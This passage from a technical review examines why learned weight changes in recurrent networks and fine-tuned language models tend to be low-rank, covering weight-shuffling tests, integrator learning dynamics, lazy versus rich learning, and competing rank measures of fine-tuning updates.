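z = wᵀB · ΔW · Bm = τẑ · (wᵀBBᵀw) · (mᵀBᵀBm),

and each bracket equals β. The brackets are large because B appears next to its own transpose. Training placed ΔW along directions that this particular W0 amplifies.

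Schuessler and colleagues tested this dependence by shuffling the entries of W0 after training, which leaves their statistics intact, while keeping ΔW. The first bracket becomes wᵀB′Bᵀw, where B′ comes from the shuffled matrix. Trips through two unrelated random matrices cancel on average, so the bracket falls from β to 1, and so does the other one. The output drops from ẑ to ẑ/β², and the loss becomes

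(1 − 1/β²)² = g⁴(2 − g²)²

times its initial value. For g = 0.6 the output falls to 41% of the target and the loss returns to 35% of where it began. Setting W0 to zero would give the same first-order result, so a shuffled random matrix is worth no more to the network than none at all.

The 35% figure is a first-order estimate. The third-order formulas give about 45% for ẑ = 0.5, evaluated at the point where they predict that the trained output equals the target. In the simulations, the loss after shuffling had a similar shape to the first-order curve but noticeably different values, especially for the larger target of 2.

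The random initial weights can also determine whether the network can learn a task. Schuessler and colleagues trained a linear network with identical input and read-out vectors to produce a cosine wave after a single input pulse. Oscillation needs a rank-two weight change, which must be built from at least two different directions. With W0 = 0, this network only ever has one direction available, and it failed to learn. With g = 0.4 or 0.8 it succeeded, because the random matrix turned the one available vector into others in different directions.

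### Three nonlinear tasks

The linear derivation came after an observation about nonlinear networks. Schuessler and colleagues trained networks of 256 units, with φ = tanh, on three tasks from neuroscience. In the flip-flop task, the network receives occasional positive or negative pulses on two channels and has to hold the sign of the latest pulse on each. In the context-dependent decision task, it receives two noisy signals and a cue marking one as relevant, and has to report the sign of the relevant signal's average. In the delayed discrimination task, it receives two pulses separated by a pause and has to report which was larger.

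They used Adam to train the input and output vectors as well as W. For networks that started with W0 = 0, the table gives the lowest rank to which ΔW could be reduced while the loss stayed close to zero.

| Task | Inputs | Outputs | Rank needed, W0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Delayed discrimination | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Across a range of strengths g of the initial random weights, the functional rank averaged between 2 and 10 in all three tasks, out of a possible 256. It rose with g in the flip-flop task and changed less in the other two. After the first few singular values, ΔW had a long tail of small but nonzero ones, which the networks did not need to perform the tasks.

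On the delayed discrimination task, the trained network needed a rank-six change, which is more than the linear theory allows. A linear network with W0 = 0 builds its whole change from its input and output vectors, and this task has three of them, so the rank could not exceed three. The extra directions must come from the tanh units, whose slopes vary with the activity. Schuessler and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinearity may generate directions their analysis misses. The number of inputs and outputs is therefore only a rough guide to the rank in a nonlinear network.

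In other respects the nonlinear networks behaved as the linear theory predicts. They learned faster as g increased, until the starting network became chaotic and learning slowed again. The size of ΔW fell as g increased and did not grow with the number of units, whereas the size of W0 grows with both. Shuffling W0 after training badly damaged performance in every task unless the random starting weights were very weak, even though ΔW was intact and a few of its directions had been enough with the original W0.

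### The sentiment-analysis network

Schuessler and colleagues then tried a more practical task, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that control what each unit keeps. It had two layers of 256 units, and they trained it on 6,920 sentences, with each word represented by a fixed list of 100 numbers.

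The final weights W had full rank and differed visibly from W0 only in the largest singular values. Schuessler and colleagues truncated the recurrent weights of both layers and the input weights of the second layer at the same time. Ten directions were enough to recover the trained network's accuracy when they kept W0 whole and truncated only ΔW, but when they truncated W itself, they needed more than half of the 256 possible directions to get close.

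Cutting W to a low rank removes most of W0, and the shuffling tests show how much a learned change can rely on W0. So the high rank that W needs is not evidence that ΔW has a high rank. The result also suggests compressing such a network by storing only a low-rank ΔW and the random seed that regenerates W0. Each of the cut matrices is 1,024×256, so a rank-10 ΔW takes 12,800 numbers instead of 262,144, and the seed adds almost nothing.

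Schuessler and colleagues offer the LSTM as a case beyond low-dimensional tasks. Its input is not low-dimensional, but the network still makes a single yes-or-no decision, which makes a low-rank change more likely. The low rank of ΔW also depends on how the network was trained. They chose a learning rate low enough for training to run smoothly. With higher rates and a rugged loss curve, ΔW replaced the starting weights, and its effective rank was much higher. They warn that penalties on large weights may also change the result.

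### Limits of the linear argument

The derivation covers one input, one output and one target value, in a very large network whose activity has settled. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Cayco-Gajic and Chadwick, 2023) proves a more general result for linear networks of any size, whether or not their activity has settled. During training by gradient descent, W never exceeds rank 2R + p + d, where R is the rank of W0, p the number of inputs and d the number of outputs, however many training steps are taken. Starting from W0 = 0, for example, a network with three inputs and two outputs stays within rank five. With a full-rank random start, the bound is larger than the size of the matrix and so does not limit the rank, which leaves the timing argument of Schuessler and colleagues as the only explanation for that case.

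For nonlinear networks, Pellegrino and colleagues instead bounded the gradient's singular values. If the singular values of either the activity over a trial or the backward error signal fall quickly, so do the gradient's. In their simulations, both sets of singular values fell roughly exponentially, even in a chaotic network, and fastest with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The bound applies to each gradient separately, so it does not limit how far the gradient's directions can change over training.

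New tasks can also add new directions. Pellegrino and colleagues trained a network to steer a simulated hand to a target, and the change in its weights from the random start had rank three. They then added a sideways force that the network had to learn to counter. The further change in the weights was much smaller, consisted mainly of two rank-one patterns, and was in different directions from the first. So the rank of the total change depends on everything the network has learned since its random start.

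*The Global Empirical NTK* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason why a single gradient step is so restricted. It shows that in a broad class of networks, including recurrent networks and transformers, the current activity at the points where weights act filters the error signal, so error directions that don't overlap with this activity produce no update. One recurrent network was very slow to learn the parts of the target that its starting activity represented poorly, so low-rank learning can be a handicap. The analysis describes the network at one moment and does not follow it through training.

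The series in τ becomes less accurate as the target grows. Its third-order term for the output contains the factor 8ẑ²β, which for g = 0.6 is 3.1 when ẑ = 0.5 but 50 when ẑ = 2. For ẑ = 2, the third-order formulas predict that the output reaches the target at s = 0.43, with σ₂ at about 6% of σ₁. Two-thirds of that output comes from the third-order term, so the omitted higher-order terms probably matter too. The simulated network still ended with one dominant direction. Very large targets can stop learning altogether. The output grows without limit as an eigenvalue of W (the factor by which W stretches a direction that it does not turn) approaches 1. With ẑ = 4 and g = 0.8, Schuessler and colleagues found that ordinary finite steps pushed an eigenvalue past 1, where the gradient diverged and training failed.

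The settled-output task also needs no memory, although *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) finds a roughly rank-one W in linear networks that start with small weights and learn to hold memories. A further condition is that the read-out weights are weak. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2023), strong read-out weights led to quite different solutions.

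Harder tasks may need many more directions. According to *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024), low-dimensional tasks produce weights with a small, fixed number of strong directions, but in large networks trained on real-world tasks, the number seems to grow with the size of the network.

Hawes and Nolan (2026) present the most direct challenge in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning to find a reward zone on a track. On half of the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agent had to work out its position by adding up its speed over time. With only the five strongest directions of its recurrent matrix, the agent kept more than 75% of its rewards, but it needed at least 224 directions to keep more than 99%. When they halved the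 speeds, networks of rank 128 earned no rewards on uncued trials. Two directions tracked the position, and many weak ones together corrected the errors that followed a change of speed.

Hawes and Nolan reduced the rank of W, not ΔW. The LSTM also needed more than half of its directions when Schuessler and colleagues reduced the rank of W, but only ten when they did the same to ΔW. The weak directions in the navigation networks might come from the random starting matrix W0, with training adding a low-rank change that uses them, or training might have created them. Keeping W0 and reducing the rank of only ΔW would distinguish these possibilities. Without that test, the navigation results show that accurate behaviour can depend on high-rank connections, but not that learning them requires a high-rank change.

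### Networks with low-rank connections by design

Neuroscientists built recurrent networks with low-rank connections long before anyone looked for such connections in trained networks. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, adds one outer product to its connection matrix for each pattern it stores. Feeding a network's output back into its units is equivalent to adding the outer product of the feedback and read-out vectors to its connection matrix. In both cases the designer chooses the form of the connections.

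Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, turned this into a general method. They added a low-rank matrix P to a random matrix, with the entries of P much smaller than the random ones in a large network. If P is the outer product of a column vector and a row vector, the average activity lies along the column vector, plus a contribution from the input. Without input, activity along the column vector dies away when the two vectors overlap little, and the network has two stable states when they overlap enough. They used this geometry to design networks by hand for four tasks, and rank two was enough for the hardest, a context-dependent decision.

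Schuessler and colleagues trained networks on their own version of that task, and those that started without random weights needed rank four. Gradient descent may not find the lowest-rank solution, but the comparison is loose because the trained networks also had to keep their output at zero until the decision.

The larger difference is in how the low-rank part relates to the random matrix. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic chose P without regard to it, so a different random matrix with the same statistics would work equally well. In the trained networks, the change is fitted to W0 and does not work with a different W0. *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (2019) analysed networks in which the two parts are correlated, but without learning, and left open whether learning produces such correlations. The shuffling experiments show that it does, at least in small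 tasks.

A designer can also impose the low rank before training, much as LoRA does. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, did this with linear networks whose recurrent matrix is a single outer product uvᵀ. The input-output behaviour of such a network depends on only four numbers, the overlaps of v and the read-out vector with u and the input vector. Six more numbers, including the lengths of the vectors, affect how the network learns but not its output. Ger and Barak built two networks that matched in the first four numbers and differed in the others. Their outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input. When both were trained on the same task, only one network's loss stalled on a long plateau.

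## How do the size of the initial weights and the need for memory alter what recurrent networks learn?

A linear recurrent network learns a rank-one change when its input is constant and its output counts only after the activity has settled, but that task requires no memory. How long a network retains an input depends on the eigenvalues of its recurrent matrix W, and random starting weights W0 may not give it the eigenvalues the task needs. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues, 2025) shows how gradient descent changes these eigenvalues. Small starting weights again lead to a rank-one change. With large starting weights, the network can solve the task while its weights hardly change, but only if the required memory is short enough.

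### The task: forgetting at the right rate

The network has N linear units whose activity h follows dh/dt = −h + Wh + u·x(t), where x(t) is now the input. The read-in vector u and the read-out vector v correspond to m and w in the previous section. The entries of W0 have variance σ²/N, so σ corresponds to g in the work of Schuessler and colleagues. The entries of u and v start with variance σ², and training changes u, v and W together.

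After a brief pulse of input, the output jumps and then dies away. The shape of this response is the network's filter,

f(t) = vᵀe^(−(I − W)t)u/(γN).

The constant γ sets the scale of the output, and a small γ has the same effect as a large α in the lazy classifiers. The target filter is e^(−c∗t), so the network should add up its past input while forgetting it at the rate c∗, which gives a memory time of 1/c∗. The input is white noise, which is uncorrelated over time, so the average squared error reduces to the squared difference between the network's filter and the target filter, summed over t.

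If u and v lie along an eigenvector of W with eigenvalue λ, the response decays at the rate 1 − λ. Without recurrence, a single unit's response decays at the rate 1. A target decay rate of c∗ = 0.2 means a memory five times as long, which requires an eigenvalue of 0.8. The eigenvalues of a random W0 fill a disc of radius σ around zero in the complex plane, so when σ = 0.2, none of them is near 0.8.

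### Alignment and escape

When the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the error is nearly the whole target. With a = γ/(1 + c∗) and s for training time, gradient descent then follows

du/ds = a·v, dv/ds = a·u, dW/ds = a²·vuᵀ/(γN).

Each vector grows in the direction of the other. Their sum grows as e^(as) while their difference shrinks as e^(−as), so two random vectors that start almost perpendicular both turn towards their average. W accumulates vuᵀ, which after alignment is the same outer product at every step. Its strength is

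θ(s) = σ²(e^(2as) − 1)/(4(1 + c∗)).

An eigenvalue leaves the disc once θ exceeds σ. By the half-edge rule, a singular-value outlier appears at the same moment. Both thresholds assume a rank-one piece unrelated to W0, which holds well early in training from small weights. Solving θ = σ for the training time gives

s_escape = ((1 + c∗)/(2γ)) · ln(1 + 4(1 + c∗)/σ).

For σ = 0.2, c∗ = 0.2 and γ = 1, the escape time is 0.6 × ln 25, or about 1.9. Starting weights a tenth as large increase it only to 3.3, because the growth is exponential.

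The formula assumes that the output is still negligible, which is not true for σ = 0.2. According to the same equations, the filter's height is 0.5 by the time of escape, half the target's height.

### Two equations for the rest of training

After alignment the gradients of u, v and W all lie along one direction, and two numbers describe the whole network. One is the common strength u of the read-in and read-out vectors along that direction. The other is the forgetting rate c, which equals 1 minus the escaped eigenvalue. The filter is u²e^(−ct), and for γ = 1 the equations are

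du/ds = u · [1/(c + c∗) − u²/(2c)]

dc/ds = −u² · [1/(c + c∗)² − u²/(4c²)].

Bordelon and colleagues write both right-hand sides with an extra factor of 2, which only makes the dynamics run twice as fast. The equations here use the same time scale as the escape formula.

In the first equation, 1/(c + c∗) is the overlap between the network's decay e^(−ct) and the target's, and it increases u. The term u²/(2c) comes from the output the network already produces, and it decreases u, so u grows as long as the overlap term is larger. The second equation has the same two terms with squared denominators, because changing the forgetting rate c alters the filter in proportion to t. Late times therefore count for more, and a slowly fading target affects c more strongly than u. Learning starts slowly because the factors in front give c almost no gradient while u is small, and make u grow in proportion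 to its own size.

The forces balance at u = 1 and c = c∗, where the network reproduces the target exactly. The table shows the solution of the equations for σ = 0.2 and c∗ = 0.2, starting from u² = 0.02 and c = 1.

| Training time s | Filter height u² | Forgetting rate c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 2.33 |
| 1.93 (escape) | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| 2.25 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.24 |
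| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 2.63 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The simple formula gives the right escape time despite its rough assumption, because saturation slows the growth of u about as much as the lengthening memory speeds it up. In simulations with 250 units, the eigenvalue followed the reduced equations closely.

The loss takes 1.9 units of time to fall by 29% and another 0.7 to fall almost to zero. Longer memories make this drop sharper for two reasons. First, most of the loss disappears only when c is close to c∗. At a given c, the best choice of u leaves a loss of 1/(2c∗) − 2c/(c + c∗)². For c∗ = 0.01, the loss starts at 50. With the best u, it is still 48 at c = 1 and 33 at c = 0.1, and the rest disappears as c falls to 0.01. Second, c falls faster as it gets smaller. With u near 1 and c well above c∗, it falls at a rate of about 3/(4c²), which is a hundred times faster at 0.1 than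 at 1. If u stays at 1 and c∗ goes to zero, c(s) = (c(0)³ − 9s/4)^(1/3), so c takes seven-eighths of the total time to halve and the remaining eighth to reach zero.

In some simulations c overshot its target before settling, because u and c need not reach their targets at the same time. At c = c∗ the second equation gives dc/ds = u²(u² − 1)/(4c∗²), which is zero only if u is already 1.

### The task does not require low rank

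A leaky integrator sounds like a one-dimensional task, so a rank-one answer may seem inevitable. It isn't. Bordelon and colleagues constructed a network that solves the task with a matrix of nearly full rank. Its units form a chain in which each passes its activity only to the next, so W has N − 1 equal singular values and no dominant direction by any measure. With the right read-out weights its loss is

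(1/(2c∗)) · ((1 − c∗)/(1 + c∗))^(2N).

With c∗ = 0.2 and fifty units, this is below 10⁻¹⁶. The low rank therefore comes from gradient descent and small random weights, at least for this task.

Even here, W0 has more energy than the learned change. With 250 units and σ = 0.2, W0 is small in each direction, but its energy across all 250 directions adds up to 10. The learned outer product has a strength of 0.8 and an energy of 0.64.

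### Oscillating targets need a pair of outliers

Suppose the target response is a decaying oscillation, e^(−c∗t)cos(ω∗t). A single real eigenvalue gives only growth or decay. A real matrix can produce oscillation only through a pair of complex conjugate eigenvalues, here 1 − c∗ ± iω∗, so the learned part of W must have rank at least two.

The first gradient already contains one outer product for each exponential in the target. With the output near zero, the gradient of W is a sum over pairs of times t′ and t″ of the outer products v(t′)u(t″)ᵀ, each weighted by the target at t′ + t″. Here u(t″) is the read-in vector after passing through the network for time t″, and v(t′) is the read-out vector after passing through it for time t′. For the integrator, the weight e^(−c∗(t′ + t″)) splits into a factor for t′ and a factor for t″, so the sum reduces to one outer product, whatever W0 is. A cosine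 is the sum of two complex exponentials and gives two outer products. A target with three forgetting rates gives three.

The second outer product differs from the first only if W0 rotates the vectors as they circulate. When W0 is very small, every v(t′) is nearly parallel to v, and the first gradient is close to rank one even for a cosine. That may be why Bordelon and colleagues saw the outliers appear one at a time at σ = 0.05. One eigenvalue emerged along the negative real axis, then a second, and the two collided and moved off the axis as a pair.

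Their theory does not cover this escape. When they instead started with a pair of outliers already outside the disc, a network of two units reproduced the path of the outliers in a network of 250, whose other eigenvalues barely moved. When the target had three real forgetting rates, the outliers collided, separated and collided again before they settled, and no reduced theory yet describes this motion.

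### Lazy learning works only for short memories

A large σ or a small γ puts the network in the lazy regime, where the filter changes while W hardly does. The filter then follows

df(t)/ds = −∫ K(t, t′)(f(t′) − f∗(t′)) dt′.

The kernel K(t, t′) measures how far a weight change that corrects the filter at time t′ also shifts it at time t. It stays constant because the weights barely move. For very large N, Bordelon and colleagues found it exactly:

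K(t, t′) = σ²e^(−t−t′) · Σₙ (n + 2)(σ²tt′)ⁿ/(n!)², with n = 0, 1, 2, …

The kernel amounts to a fixed stock of building blocks, e^(−t)tⁿ/n! for each n, with a strength of σ^(n+1)√(n + 2). The n-th block corresponds to a signal that has gone round the random network n times and lost a factor of σ on each trip. In the same blocks the target is

e^(−c∗t) = e^(−t) · Σₙ (1 − c∗)ⁿtⁿ/n!,

so it needs the n-th block in the amount (1 − c∗)ⁿ. Dividing what the target needs by what the network supplies gives coefficients that behave like ((1 − c∗)/σ)ⁿ. Their squares have a finite sum only if

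1 − σ < c∗ < 1 + σ.

Otherwise, an exact fit needs an infinite weight change in the lazy theory, so the network must leave the lazy regime to fit the target.

Lazy learning can use only forgetting rates that already lie within the random network's spectrum. The starting network must be stable, which requires σ < 1. The longest memory lazy learning can produce is 1/(1 − σ), or 2 time units for σ = 0.5 and 10 for σ = 0.9. The c∗ = 0.2 integrator needs σ above 0.8. For oscillating targets, the condition is √((1 − c∗)² + ω∗²) < σ, which no stable starting network meets for the bell with c∗ = 0.1 and ω∗ = 1.

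Simulations roughly agree with the threshold. With σ = 0.98 and a target eigenvalue of 0.7, no eigenvalue moved visibly during training. In networks of 250 units, the relative weight change rose only gradually as the target eigenvalue passed σ. Bordelon and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the networks and to limited training time, since a network that stops training early does not need to make the infinite change.

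Rich and lazy networks also end up with different activity. In their 2023 study of trained recurrent networks, Schuessler and colleagues call a solution aligned when the read-out vector lies along the strongest directions of activity, and oblique when the two are poorly correlated. Small read-out weights gave aligned solutions that were similar across networks, while large ones gave oblique solutions that varied widely and included a feedback loop that suppresses noise in the output. The integrator theory describes step by step how aligned solutions emerge.

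### A vanishing weight change can have a large effect

Schuessler and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that training a wide recurrent network may not be lazy even when every entry of ΔW is tiny, which would normally mean lazy training in a feedforward network. A ΔW that is negligible compared with W0 can still create a large outlier eigenvalue, and the output of their linear network diverges as an eigenvalue approaches 1.

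A direction with eigenvalue λ amplifies a constant input by 1/(1 − λ), so the gain is 50 when λ = 0.98. Adding an outer product of strength 0.01 along that direction raises the eigenvalue to 0.99 and doubles the gain to 100, whereas the linear approximation around W0 predicts 75. With 1,000 units and σ = 0.9, W0 has a size of 28.5, so this change is only about 0.04% of it. A change of 0.02 would make the gain infinite, while the linear approximation predicts 100. For the approximation to hold, ΔW has to be small compared with the gap 1 − λ, and comparing it with W0 can be badly misleading.

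The same sensitivity makes long memories hard to train. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, studied a single unit that updates in discrete steps, h → λh + x, where x is white noise. The variance of its activity is 1/(1 − λ²), and the mean square of its sensitivity to λ is (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³. As λ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the variance rises from 5.3 to 50 and the mean-square sensitivity rises from 264 to about 251,000. The unit is stable throughout, so this difficulty is different from exploding gradients in unstable networks. Inputs that are correlated over time make it worse.

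The reduced loss of the integrator has the same cubic dependence. With u = 1, its curvature at the solution is 1/(2c∗³), so a tenfold longer memory makes the curvature a thousand times larger and shrinks the largest safe learning step by the same factor. In a fully connected W, each entry typically affects every eigenvalue, so the loss becomes sensitive to changes across the whole matrix. Zucchet and Orvieto argue that networks with separate units, each with its own λ, can control this sensitivity better by rescaling the inputs and by using a parameter that changes λ more finely near 1. LSTMs and modern state-space models, a family of linear recurrent layers, have some of these features built in.

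### Noise picks the direction

In the noiseless integrator, the direction of the rank-one change is the average of the initial u and v, so it depends on how the network happened to be initialized. When Vastola and Rajan added noise to the units that was stronger along some directions than others, this dependence mostly disappeared. W still became approximately rank one, but along the least noisy direction.

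The reason is a difference in growth rates. Let ν be the noise level along a direction. With a leak of 1 and no penalty on the weights, the components of u and v along it grow at the rate

−ν/4 + √(ν²/16 + 1/(1 + c∗)²).

For c∗ = 0.2 this is 0.81 for the quiet direction (ν = 0.1) and 0.62 for the noisy one (ν = 1). If both start equal, the quiet direction is almost nine times as strong as the noisy one by the time the quiet one has grown ten-thousandfold. Smaller initial weights lengthen this phase, so the network favors the quiet direction more strongly.

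Noise also makes the strengths of the read-in, u, and the read-out, v, diverge. Without noise, u² − v² never changes, so vectors that start equally strong stay equally strong. With noise, the network can reduce the noise in its output by shrinking v and enlarging u, since the filter depends only on their product. If nothing limits the weights, u grows without bound and v goes to zero. A penalty of strength κ on both vectors prevents this, but above a critical noise level of about 1/(2c∗κ), for small κ, the best network has no output at all. The critical level is higher for longer memories, because giving up on them increases the loss more.

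Vastola and Rajan also froze u and v at 1, so that the network could adapt to noise only by changing how fast it forgets. The best forgetting rate is then c∗√(1 + ν)/(2 − √(1 + ν)). At ν = 1 the network forgets 2.4 times as fast as the target, and when ν ≥ 3 training drives the forgetting rate towards infinity.

### Several channels and sequences of fixed length

The integrator has one input and one output, but Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, allow many of each. They use sequences of T steps where only the final output counts. They assume that inputs are unrelated over time and that the network's directions already match the task's, as they roughly do after an early alignment phase. The network then splits into separate channels, each with a recurrent strength b and an input-output strength ac. A channel weights the input at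 step i by acb^(T−i).

Like feedforward networks, recurrent networks learn channels with strong correlations first. Among equally strong channels, they learn a channel faster if its correlations come late in the sequence. With b = 0.5 and T = 10, for example, the first input's effect on the output and the error passed back to the weights from that input are both multiplied by 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

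The loss of each channel also contains the term a²c²(1 − b^(2T))/(1 − b²), which grows with b. Other terms cancel it if the channel can fit the task exactly; otherwise it acts as a penalty on memory. Proca and colleagues gave channels tasks with one rule for the last input and a conflicting rule for the earlier ones. When the last input mattered most, b went to nearly zero, and the channel contributed no direction to W. When the earlier inputs gained enough weight, b jumped to a nonzero value. The rank of the learned W then depends on how many channels have a lower loss with memory than without it, which can be fewer than the number of inputs or outputs.

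They also measured how far the tangent kernel moved during training, for sequences of one to eight steps. With one step, the network is an ordinary feedforward network. The kernel moved more for longer sequences, and it moved substantially even when the starting weights were fairly large. This fits the threshold for lazy integrators, since longer sequences require more memory. However, these networks were small, and Proca and colleagues note that enough width or large enough weights can still make learning lazy.

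### The rank of the starting weights

So far W0 has been a full-rank random matrix of varying size. In *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2023) held the size fixed and varied the rank. They reduced random matrices to lower rank, rescaled them to the original size, and used them to initialize nonlinear recurrent networks. The tasks were three decision and memory tasks from neuroscience and the classification of handwritten digits presented as sequences. They trained the networks to comparable losses and then measured the size of the weight change, how much the similarities between a network's responses to different inputs had changed, and how much the tangent kernel had changed direction. By all three measures, learning was richer from low-rank initial weights than from high-rank ones.

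Their explanation is that a low-rank W0 covers a few random directions. In d dimensions, the subspace spanned by r random directions contains on average only r/d of the squared length of a random task direction, so the weights must change a lot to learn the task. A high-rank W0 already responds somewhat in every direction. Their proof covers the average over tasks for a two-layer linear feedforward network with small weights and uncorrelated inputs.

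After rescaling, a low-rank matrix of the same total size tends to have larger leading eigenvalues because it concentrates its energy in fewer directions. This alone could change how the network learns, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the leading eigenvalue held fixed instead, and found similar trends. They also found richer learning from starting matrices modelled on brain circuits, including one based on electron microscopy of real connections. All of these matrices had lower effective rank than a random matrix.

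A low-rank W0 can still give lazy learning if it already points along the task. In the two-layer network, a rank-one start along the target direction kept the kernel nearly fixed in direction, although the initial error was high because the output weights were still random. Starts that matched only the dominant features of the data also gave lazier learning, as did starting a recurrent network with weights from a pretrained one. The effect of W0 depends on whether its directions are the ones the task needs. Rank is a reasonable proxy for this when the weights are random, but it may not be when earlier training has shaped them.

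### The same matrix can learn at different speeds

Even the full initial matrix W0 does not always determine how training proceeds. In the rank-one networks of Ger and Barak, W equals uvᵀ/N and training adjusts u and v separately. Multiplying u by 4 and dividing v by 4 leaves W, and so the network's memory, unchanged. But the rate at which a gradient moves the eigenvalue is proportional to |u|² + |v|², so if u and v were originally the same length, the rescaled network would start to adjust its memory about eight times as fast.

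Lengths and other quantities hidden from the output also affect whether a network's weights record its training history. Ger and Barak trained such a network on one forgetting rate, then on a second, then on the first again. Under plain gradient descent, both the visible and the hidden quantities returned exactly to their earlier values, so the weights kept no trace of the second task. This happened because training conserves a matrix that ties the solution to the starting weights, a many-dimensional version of the fixed difference u² − v² in the integrator. When the training labels contained random errors, the matrix was no longer conserved, and the hidden quantities drifted while the network's output stayed almost the same.

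## Is the change made by full fine-tuning of a language model low-rank?

In fine-tuning, W0 is the pretrained matrix and ΔW, usually called the update, is the change made by further training. Full fine-tuning, like pretraining from random weights, does not limit the rank of ΔW. The published findings seem to contradict each other. Two groups measured updates and reported very high ranks, while others reduced updates to a few dozen directions and lost little accuracy.

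### Two reports of high rank

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and counted the directions of ΔW needed to capture 90% of its energy. After the first 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA ranks of about 8 to 64. It rose with further training and was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices.

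In one 4096×4096 query matrix, about 2,000 directions were needed to hold 90% of the update's energy. A pure noise matrix of that size needs about 2,090, or 51% of its directions, so by energy rank this update is hard to tell from noise. Biderman and colleagues reached a similar view by adding faint Gaussian noise to a weight matrix, which gave a spectrum much like that of the fine-tuned matrix. But that comparison is weak evidence about the update ΔW. Adding ΔW to the original weights W0 moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, so the large singular values of W0 barely change under any small update, structured or not.

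They measured only continued pretraining, and they point out that a task may need fewer directions than reconstructing ΔW does.

The other report concerns reinforcement learning, which makes a model's well-rewarded answers more likely, and preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after such training. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the updates had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank, even though 68.5% to 81.4% of the weights had not changed. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that training had selected a small set of weights that spans almost the whole space.

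Changes scattered like this almost always have full rank. A diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, even though each row has only one nonzero entry. If training changed a random 19% of the entries of a 4096×4096 matrix by random amounts, each row of the change would have about 780 nonzero entries, and the change would almost certainly have full rank. The exact rank would be close to the maximum for nearly any sparse update, so we can learn little about this update from it.

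### One update, five measures

Altaf set out to explain why such reports disagree with the impression that updates are small and structured. Altaf trained all the attention and feed-forward weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on 10,000 examples of instructions with answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), for three passes over the data. Altaf then computed five rank measures for every ΔW and compared them with those for noise, the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives averages over the 168 matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, as percentages of the maximum rank.

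| Measure | Instruction update | Noise | Pretrained W0 | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.6% | 2% |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 12% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 59.0% | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% | 53.7% | 49% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 78% |

The noise values are higher than those of a square matrix because most of these matrices are rectangular.

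The threshold count puts the update at 97% of full rank, which looks like noise, but the update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The measures differ for the same reason as in the earlier example of one strong direction added to noise, except that here several directions are strong. The strongest holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. The remaining directions form a long, slowly decaying tail of weak ones.

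The concentration does not come from a single unusual direction. When Altaf removed the strongest one, stable rank was still lower for the update (12.6%) than for noise (44.0%).

The tail also holds a large share of the energy, however. In the released update of another model, Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf split each ΔW at its stable rank, which on average puts about an eighth of the directions in the top part. Those directions held 41% of the energy and the tail held 59%. Storing such an update accurately takes hundreds of directions per matrix, as Biderman and colleagues found.

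The query matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B are 896×896, and the stable rank of their instruction updates averages about 29, compared with 226 for noise and 52 for the pretrained matrix. The gap is larger in SmolLM2, where the updates' average stable rank is 2.5% of the maximum, compared with 35.4% for noise.

On average, the updates were also more concentrated than the pretrained matrices, by about half in Qwen and by three-quarters or more in SmolLM2. The exception was Qwen's feed-forward matrices that write a layer's result back to the model's main stream of activations, where the instruction update was about as concentrated as the pretrained matrix W0.

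The threshold count also depends heavily on its cut-off. When it includes only singular values above a tenth of the largest, instead of a hundredth, the count for the same update is 18% below the count for noise, instead of 2%. As Altaf points out, Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the tolerance behind their 99%, so we can't tell how strong a direction had to be to be counted.

### Does the shape depend on what the model learned?

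A concentrated update might be a sign that the model had learned something specific, such as how to follow instructions. To test this, Altaf repeated the fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article shuffled. Altaf kept the optimiser settings the same and the number of tokens nearly the same.

Another run used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Its control used the same 10,000 pairs but swapped the two answers in a random half of them, so there was no overall preference to learn. Altaf ran DPO only on Qwen, starting from the instruction-tuned model, so W0 in those two rows is the instruction-tuned matrix. Stable ranks are again percentages of the maximum.

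| Training data | Qwen: stable rank | Qwen: energy in top direction | SmolLM2: stable rank | SmolLM2: energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
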